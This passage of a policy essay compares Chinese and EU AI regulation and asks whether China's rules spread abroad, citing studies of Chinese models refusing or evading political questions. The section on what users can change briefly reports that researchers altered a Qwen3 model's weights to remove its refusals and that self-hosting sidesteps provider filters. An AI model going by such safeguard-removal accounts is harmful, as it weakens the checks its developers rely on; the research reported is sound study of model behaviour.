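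The Omnibus also relaxed some smaller duties. For example, companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, whereas the original Act required them to ensure that staff knew enough about it. But the Omnibus left much of the Act in place. On 2 August 2026 the transparency rules began to apply, and the AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm, explains that the Office can demand documents, test a model, order changes and impose fines.

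Both systems have become less strict than their drafters first intended, but they remain far apart. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) says that Chinese AI companies face perhaps the heaviest compliance burden in the world, even after three years of simpler procedures. The EU's rules for high-risk uses are stricter than China's, so postponing them has narrowed the gap for now, but it will widen again when they apply.

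### Child protection and political control

China's draft rules on AI companions, from December 2025, are the best evidence that China and the EU share some concerns. They covered AI that imitates human personality and engages users emotionally. The draft responded to worries about addiction and suicide, and Chinese experts often cited the case of an American teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. Singer and Sheehan describe the draft as a significant move beyond China's early focus on controlling information.

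The final version, from April 2026, is generally easier on companies but stricter where children are involved. It covers only services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exempts tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft required a human employee to take over a conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. Providers must now instead take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This is probably better for users too, since a stranger suddenly joining a conversation that seemed private could make a crisis worse.

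Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They need parental consent for users under 14 and must create modes for different age groups. The rules also forbid content that might lead minors to copy unsafe behaviour or develop extreme emotions.

The AI Act has no separate rules for companion chatbots, but it requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines and bans AI that harmfully exploits people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age. From December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. In 2026, China and the EU both made things easier for the AI industry while adding protections for children.

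The closest parallel to China's rules on AI companions is in California. A 2025 state law requires chatbots to remind users to take a break after three hours, while the Chinese draft set the threshold at two. Singer and Sheehan note that Chinese experts follow American regulation closely and often adapt parts of it. So when Chinese rules resemble foreign ones, they were not necessarily modeled on the EU's.

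China and the EU protect children in similar ways, but China also imposes political duties on providers. A companion chatbot that generates text for the Chinese public is also a generative AI service, so its output must uphold the "Core Socialist Values". Its provider must therefore protect teenagers from unhealthy attachment and also stop the chatbot from criticising the Communist Party. European law has no duty like the second, and nothing in the Omnibus moves towards one.

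### Who can challenge a decision

Both systems let people complain. In the EU, any person or company can use an online tool to report a provider that the AI Office supervises, and whistleblowers and companies that build on someone else's model have separate channels. National authorities handle complaints about most other systems. China's generative AI measures let users report violations to the authorities.

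The difference is greater when a company wants to contest a regulator's action. A company that the Commission fines under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models can go to the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Chinese companies can ask for an administrative review or sue an agency, but the courts operate under the Communist Party's leadership. Challenges are harder still in the filing process for large models. Its consultations and tests have no explicit legal basis, so a company that is still waiting may have no formal refusal to contest. The company also has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials who will handle its next filing.

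### Severe risks from advanced models

The EU has gone further than China in turning concern about catastrophic risks into law. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. Most of these developers have signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission (2026), and the AI Office held technical talks with them throughout the year before its powers took effect.

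China has been paying more attention to these risks too, but up to spring 2026 it relied mainly on political statements, voluntary commitments and technical guidance. In 2025 Xi warned the party's Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks. Around the same time, sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments much like those that companies from around the world made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. China also set up an association that describes itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes.

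The technical work may matter more, because Chinese regulators often use standards to spell out what vague rules require. In September 2025 a national standards body published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers dangers ranging from emotional dependence on chatbots to loss of human control. In 2026 the standards committee TC260 published a 90-page report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It identifies eleven threats and proposes eight new standards. Most of the report concerns immediate problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

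China has one binding measure that applies to AI before it becomes a product. Under rules issued on 2 April 2026, universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they begin, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The AI Act, by contrast, largely exempts research and development before a system goes on the market. How much the Chinese reviews will do about severe risks depends on details that were still missing that month. Two state research institutes had only announced plans for standards on how to assess risks and what skills reviewers need.

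## Have China's AI rules spread to other countries?

China's AI rules do not seem to have spread much as law. Vietnam and Kazakhstan, two neighbours that might have copied them, passed AI laws in late 2025 that look more European than Chinese. Companies also have little reason to follow China's rules outside China. But some Chinese political censorship reaches other countries through the AI models that Chinese companies publish for anyone to download.

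### Why companies don't follow China's rules worldwide

Bradford expects a Brussels effect when five conditions hold: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, consumers who cannot be moved elsewhere, and products that are costly to vary by market. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) adapted these conditions to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. In their account, when the EU adopts a rule, a company decides whether to stay in the European market, and then whether to sell its EU-compliant product elsewhere too or make a second version. A de facto Brussels effect requires the company to stay and to sell the same compliant product elsewhere.

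China is a huge market, but few foreign AI companies have a chatbot business there. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). A company that does not sell in China has no product built to China's rules that it could sell elsewhere.

The CAC is capable enough for this purpose. Its officials may not follow every technical detail, but they do check on companies. Pan and Xu describe a campaign from April to July 2025, after which the CAC reported that the AI company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

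Strict rules spread more easily when foreign customers value them. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some customers to treat compliance with EU law as a sign that a product is trustworthy. China's political content rules are strict, but a customer in Brazil, for example, seems unlikely to pay more for a chatbot because it upholds the "Core Socialist Values".

The condition about consumers holds in China as much as in Europe. An investor can move money to escape a financial rule, but consumers in Shanghai mostly don't move away, so a company that wants them as customers has to accept China's rules.

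China does not meet the last condition. The generative AI measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they let a company run a censored chatbot there and a different one abroad. Internet companies are used to making separate products. ByteDance, for example, built Douyin for China and TikTok for other countries. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that China could produce a de facto effect of its own because companies so often made separate products for the Chinese market, but they made an exception for products that Chinese firms export.

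Some features cost more to vary between countries than others. A company that has to change something fundamental early in development may end up maintaining two versions in parallel, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". A keyword filter between the user and the model is easy to leave out abroad. But if the company has trained the model itself to refuse certain questions, it would need a second version without those refusals for use abroad.

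### The Beijing effect

*The Beijing Effect* (Erie and Streinz, 2021) adapts Bradford's phrase to describe a different mechanism, in which Chinese influence begins with physical infrastructure such as fibre-optic cables, antennas and data centres. Chinese companies supply this infrastructure, often under the government's "Digital Silk Road" programme, and whoever builds and maintains a network has considerable influence over where its data goes.

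Host governments also help spread Chinese influence. They ask for the infrastructure because they want to develop, and some imitate China's approach because they want "data sovereignty" (control over data within their borders). Trade law is a third route. *China's Influence in Global Data Governance Explained*, a Guarini Global summary by Erie and Streinz of their own work, compares two trade agreements. The Trans-Pacific Partnership lets members challenge each other's restrictions on data transfers, while the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which includes China, lets each member judge for itself which restrictions it needs.

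Erie and Streinz studied legal documents and did fieldwork in one host country over four years. They argue that much depends on what the host government wants, and they reject the common view that China exports a ready-made authoritarian system to every country. But they also call data sovereignty illusory, since the Chinese party-state keeps varying degrees of control over the companies that supply the equipment. A government that buys Chinese infrastructure to escape dependence on American companies may become dependent on Chinese ones instead.

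Erie and Streinz agree with Bradford that Beijing cannot replicate the Brussels effect, which relies on global companies choosing to apply European law outside Europe. In their account, Chinese influence spreads through Chinese suppliers of digital infrastructure instead. Their fieldwork in one country can show how this happens but not how common it is. They also studied data governance, and finished before China had written its generative AI rules, so their work can't show whether other countries have adopted those rules. It does suggest looking for Chinese influence in language models that foreign companies build on, since these are also a kind of infrastructure.

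### Censorship as a default setting

In 2023, Sheehan predicted that China's rules would spread to other countries as default settings, an idea close to the Beijing effect. His prediction covered language models and even the safety features of self-driving cars in Europe. Researchers have since collected a good deal of evidence on language models, nearly all of it about political censorship.

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five non-Chinese models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. The models dated from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer about 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The non-Chinese models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some answers were worse than refusals. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel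 Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply more cautious about everything. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the generative AI measures took effect. That is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM also came from a university, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown a cause.

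In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes closer to Sheehan's question. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. They gave the requests, in English, to four Chinese models: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

| Setting of the request | Refusals by Chinese models | Refusals by American models |
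|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city to a Chinese one, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors worried more about collective action than about criticism.

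*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused about 31% of queries on sensitive Chinese topics, whether they were asked in English or Chinese, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models dodged the request without openly refusing in about 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals therefore makes the models look more helpful in Chinese than they are.

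Newer models still behave this way. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will assist with information operations, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving benign claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China.

These results support part of Sheehan's prediction. A user in Indonesia who asks a Chinese model about Tiananmen Square may well encounter a Chinese restriction, even though China's generative AI measures don't require it there. But a user who wants help with a petition in Jakarta will probably get it, if the models treat Jakarta like other foreign cities. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures, using the six official UN languages, and found that censorship mostly suited the provider's domestic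 audience. Chinese models seem to export China's sensitivities about itself, but not a general system for controlling speech. Other parts of China's rules, such as identity checks and the algorithm registry, cannot spread through the models at all.

### What users can change

Foreign users can avoid some of these restrictions by running Chinese models themselves. Many of the models are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model on their own computer. Doing so avoids any filter on the company's own service, but any restrictions built into the weights remain.

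Liu and colleagues could not separate the model's own refusals from blocks by a provider's filter and counted both as refusals, so some of the 86.1% might disappear when users run the model on their own machines. Other research suggests that much of it would remain. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier study found that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its output, which would not happen if it came only from a filter. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature in both R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 that the researchers associate with alignment to the Chinese government.

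Skilled users can alter the weights too. *Refusal Steering* (2025) modified a Qwen3 model so that it answered political questions it had refused, including one about what young Chinese people think of their political system. The paper describes the new answer as balanced and free of anti-Chinese propaganda.

Most people who use a Chinese model will never do any of this and will instead use an app that another company built on it, perhaps without knowing which model the app contains. Pan and Xu warn that these companies could pass on censorship by accident, and that users may not notice. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, it refused to answer, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

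The number of people affected could be large. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. In 2026, developers downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models about 2.045 billion times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, compared with 418 million times for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. These figures come from an August 2026 Hugging Face report, as cited in CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

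Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, since one developer can download it many times and one copy can serve millions of people. The number of models that others have built from Qwen may be a better measure of its influence. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026), while Hugging Face counts 151,448 on its own site, according to Constellation Research. Even the lower figure is 2.6 times the number built from Meta's models. Rai also reports that Alibaba sells Qwen through its cloud service to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa, which is close to what Sheehan had in mind.

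But open weights also weaken China's control over the models it exports. Hugging Face (2026) points out that governments can adapt an open model to local data under their own laws and run it on their own hardware. Unlike the buyer of a Chinese 5G network, a country that downloads Qwen can keep using and changing it without the supplier's help.

### Have other governments copied the rules?

Siegmann and Anderljung saw some chance that governments sharing the Communist Party's regulatory goals would adopt Chinese-style AI rules. Vietnam and Kazakhstan seem more likely than most to do so, since both border China, have authoritarian governments and joined WAICO as founding members.

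Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, and VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the Vietnamese government's translation. Kazakhstan's AI law took effect on 18 January 2026. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (2026), by Khamidullina and Greshnikov, two lawyers at the firm Aequitas, is the best guide to it.

| | China's first three AI rules | EU AI Act | Vietnam | Kazakhstan |
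|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | None | Yes, with some uses banned | High, medium and low, plus bans | High, medium and minimal, plus bans |
| Filing with the state | Algorithm registry, for services that could sway or mobilise the public | Database of high-risk systems | Notice to the science ministry, for high and medium risk | State lists of "trusted" high-risk systems |
| Assessment | Security assessment of services that must file | Conformity assessment of high-risk systems | Conformity assessment of high-risk systems before use | Audits of high-risk systems in critical digital infrastructure |
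| Political content | "Core Socialist Values" and a long list of prohibited content | No equivalent | No false content that could seriously harm national security or public order | No output that national law prohibits |
| Labels on AI content | Visible and hidden | Visible and hidden | Visible and hidden | Visible and hidden |

The labeling requirements are little help in showing who copied whom, since China and the EU both have them. The risk tiers and bans suggest European influence. Both countries prohibit AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, and Kazakhstan also bans most social scoring, as the AI Act does.

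There is direct evidence that Vietnam borrowed from foreign AI rules. VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the state news agency, says that the safeguards for high-risk systems draw on EU and South Korean models, and compares the support for industry to Japan's. It does not mention China, though this is weak evidence because the Vietnamese government might not want to advertise a Chinese influence. The text of the law also suggests EU rather than Chinese influence. Its definition of an AI system closely follows the AI Act's, although both resemble an earlier OECD definition. Like the AI Act, it divides labelling duties between providers and users and lightens them for works of art.

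The part of Vietnam's law that looks most like China's rules is the requirement to notify the government before launching a medium-risk system. These systems include AI that could confuse people who don't realise they are dealing with a machine, so the requirement may cover ordinary chatbots. The EU has no similar requirement. Unlike China, though, Vietnam does not require providers to submit blocked keywords or answers to political test questions as part of the notice, in which they report how risky they consider the system to be. They also send it to the science ministry, while Chinese companies file with the body that controls online content.

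Vietnam did not need a Chinese model for its ban on harmful false content, which the CAC would also favor, because it had restricted political speech long before it regulated AI. Basu likewise argues that domestic politics is the main reason internet shutdowns and content blocking have spread to countries as different as Iran, Russia, India and Indonesia.

Khamidullina and Greshnikov call the bans in Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) "broadly consistent" with the European approach, but that similarity doesn't prove that the drafters borrowed from it. Other parts of the law seem to be Kazakhstan's own, or at least not European. Its risk tiers depend on what would happen if a system failed or stopped working, whereas the EU AI Act's depend on the harm a system's use could do. The law also defines AI by its ability to imitate human thinking, which the AI Act does not.

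So far, the two laws fit Basu's view that developing countries use Chinese AI selectively. He doubts that these countries will adopt China's vision wholesale, because a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on internet governance did not win them over. But two laws are a small sample, and a government could still adopt Chinese methods later through ministry orders, which attract less attention.

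China itself has borrowed from Europe. Erie and Streinz note that the draft of China's Personal Information Protection Law followed the EU's data protection law in places, and Siegmann and Anderljung list Chinese rules on chemicals and hazardous substances modeled on European ones.

### The 2022 forecast and Europe's reach

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in August 2022 that Europe's influence on AI regulation would probably exceed both China's and America's. They expected other governments to copy parts of the AI Act, and Vietnam has done so. They were less sure about the bans, which they thought unlikely to change what companies sold abroad. But governments can copy a ban that companies have no reason to follow abroad, and Kazakhstan's list suggests that some will.

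The forecast that companies would apply the EU's high-risk rules worldwide, for products such as medical devices and software that manages workers, has not been properly tested. The Omnibus postponed those rules, so companies do not yet have to follow them even in Europe. Vietnam's law took effect 21 months before the first of the EU's high-risk rules will apply, although the scope of its own high-risk rules depends on a list from the prime minister.

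The delay also weakens one of the conditions for a Brussels effect, the EU's capacity to produce well-crafted rules. Siegmann and Anderljung rated that capacity as high, which is harder to believe now that late standards have delayed some of the rules. By 2025, Bradford was also worried about Europe's commitment to its own model. If the EU keeps softening the Act, other governments will have less reason to treat it as the standard to meet, and companies will have fewer EU-required practices to extend abroad.

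Siegmann and Anderljung were right to single out exports in China's case. They wrote three months before ChatGPT's release, when few people expected developers around the world to soon be building on Chinese language models.
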